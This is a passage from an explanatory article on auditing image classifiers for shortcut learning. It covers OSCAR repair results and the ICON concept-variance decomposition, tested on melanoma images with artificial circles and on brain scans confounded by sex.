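The gap narrowed for all five datasets, and overall accuracy stayed about the same or rose. One adjustment of ResNet50 narrowed the gap less, by 0.1 to 7.7 points. As a control, the researchers shuffled the shortcut maps before suppressing the regions they marked, which mostly made no difference or made results worse. But the successful adjustment also amplified the task regions. Suppression alone didn't reliably narrow the gap for lymph nodes and skin lesions, where the shortcut may lie in the staining, colour or resolution of the whole image.

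Both OSCAR and its extension require a balanced network, which has a smaller gap (last column) than the repaired network in every row, so a developer who can train one might simply use it instead. The methods are more useful for diagnosis, for instance when there is too little balanced data to train a good classifier but enough to train a reference. In either case, the developer has to suspect a particular attribute, have labels for it, and find enough images of the rare combinations.

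### ICON: dividing up a layer's variance

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the same month, needs no second network. It starts from a weakness of the usual tests on activations. A small classifier may detect black circles in a layer's activations because the network uses them, or because the circles accompany melanoma in the images chosen for the audit. TCAV scores can be confounded in the same way.

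ICON (Independent Canonical Concepts) considers all labelled concepts together, including the class that the network is supposed to predict. It works as follows:

1. Record a layer's activations for the audit images, and rescale every neuron and every concept to the same average and spread.
2. Find the weighted combination of neurons and the weighted combination of concepts that vary together most strongly. This technique is called partial least squares.
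3. Subtract that pair of combinations from the data and look for the next pair. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1 percent.
4. Calculate what share of the layer's variance the concepts explain through each pair.
5. Divide that share among the individual concepts. The concept with the largest weight comes first and receives everything it can explain, and each later concept receives only what it adds.

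If $I_k$ is the total share of concept $k$ and $u$ is the share that no concept explains, then

$$\sum_k I_k + u = 1 .$$

The last step matters most when concepts are correlated. Suppose a layer has only one neuron, and circles and melanoma have a correlation of 0.8 in the audit images. In the first two rows below, the neuron has a correlation of 0.9 with the concept that drives it.

| What drives the neuron | Variance explained by circles alone | ICON, melanoma | ICON, circles | Unexplained |
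|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 52% | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| Circles | 81% | 0% | 81% | 19% |
| Both, melanoma very slightly more | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0% |

In the first row, a test of circles alone would raise a false alarm, which ICON avoids. The drawback appears in the third row, where circles are responsible for nearly half of the neuron's behaviour, but melanoma comes first and is credited with all the variance that the two share. Rane and colleagues describe this rule as a convention that reduces false positives. It can also hide a real shortcut when the artifact and the class are strongly correlated in the audit images, so it is safer to choose images in which they aren't.

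To check ICON, the researchers trained ten VGG-16 networks on ISIC2019 with a black microscope circle inserted in 0, 10, 20, and so on up to 90 percent of the melanoma images. They measured how much more accurate each network was on test images with the same share of circles as its training images than on images without any. This gain rose from 0.2 points at 10 percent to 7.0 points at 90 percent. The circle's share of the variance that ICON assigned to concepts and classes at the output rose from about 0 to 43 percent.

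That gain in accuracy is a limited measure of reliance because it reflects only the melanomas that the circle helped the network recognise. When Pahde and colleagues added circles to every test image, a VGG16 network lost most of its accuracy, although only a fifth of its melanoma training images contained circles. Transplanting the artifact onto images of all classes would have been a stronger standard for ICON as well.

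Circles were detectable in the early layers of the network trained without them, because the audit images contained them, but they had almost disappeared a few layers before the output. In the network trained with circles in 40 percent of the melanoma images, they accounted for a large part of the variance through to the output.

Two further tests checked for false alarms. In the first, the researchers took the network trained without circles and audited it on images in which the correlation between circles and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always assigned less than 1 percent to circles in the last two layers, while the score from a small classifier reached 12 percent. In the second, they added timestamps to images that already had circles and audited the network trained with circles in 40 percent of the melanoma images. No network had been trained on images with timestamps. ICON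 assigned less than 1 percent to timestamps, even when the two artifacts had a correlation of 0.95, while a TCAV score based on the difference of averages gave timestamps about 9 percent.

These tests don't include a network that relies on the circle and is audited on images in which circles and melanoma are strongly correlated, which is where the third row of the toy table predicts trouble. The network "without circles" may also have been trained on some images with circles. The researchers removed 795 images with natural circles, but Wegley and colleagues found dark corners or frames in thousands of images in the same dataset.

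In a more practical check, Rane and colleagues trained a network to distinguish binge drinkers from other people using brain scans. It was 60.0 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing. ICON attributed more of the output to sex than to any other concept, and almost nothing further to drinking itself. When the researchers trained a new network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy was only 53.3 percent, so most of the first network's apparent ability to detect drinking had depended on sex.

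ICON needs the network's activations and a few hundred labelled images, but not the original training data or a balanced network. In simulated images where the researchers knew the true importance of every concept, its accuracy levelled off at about 250 images. Like an artifact direction, ICON captures only what the network encodes linearly.

It also can't identify a concept that nobody has labelled. In a network that estimates age from brain scans, age accounted for about 77 percent of the output's variance and 30 other concepts for very little, which left about 22 percent unexplained. The unexplained part could reflect an unrecorded artifact, or anything about age or the other concepts that the network encodes nonlinearly.
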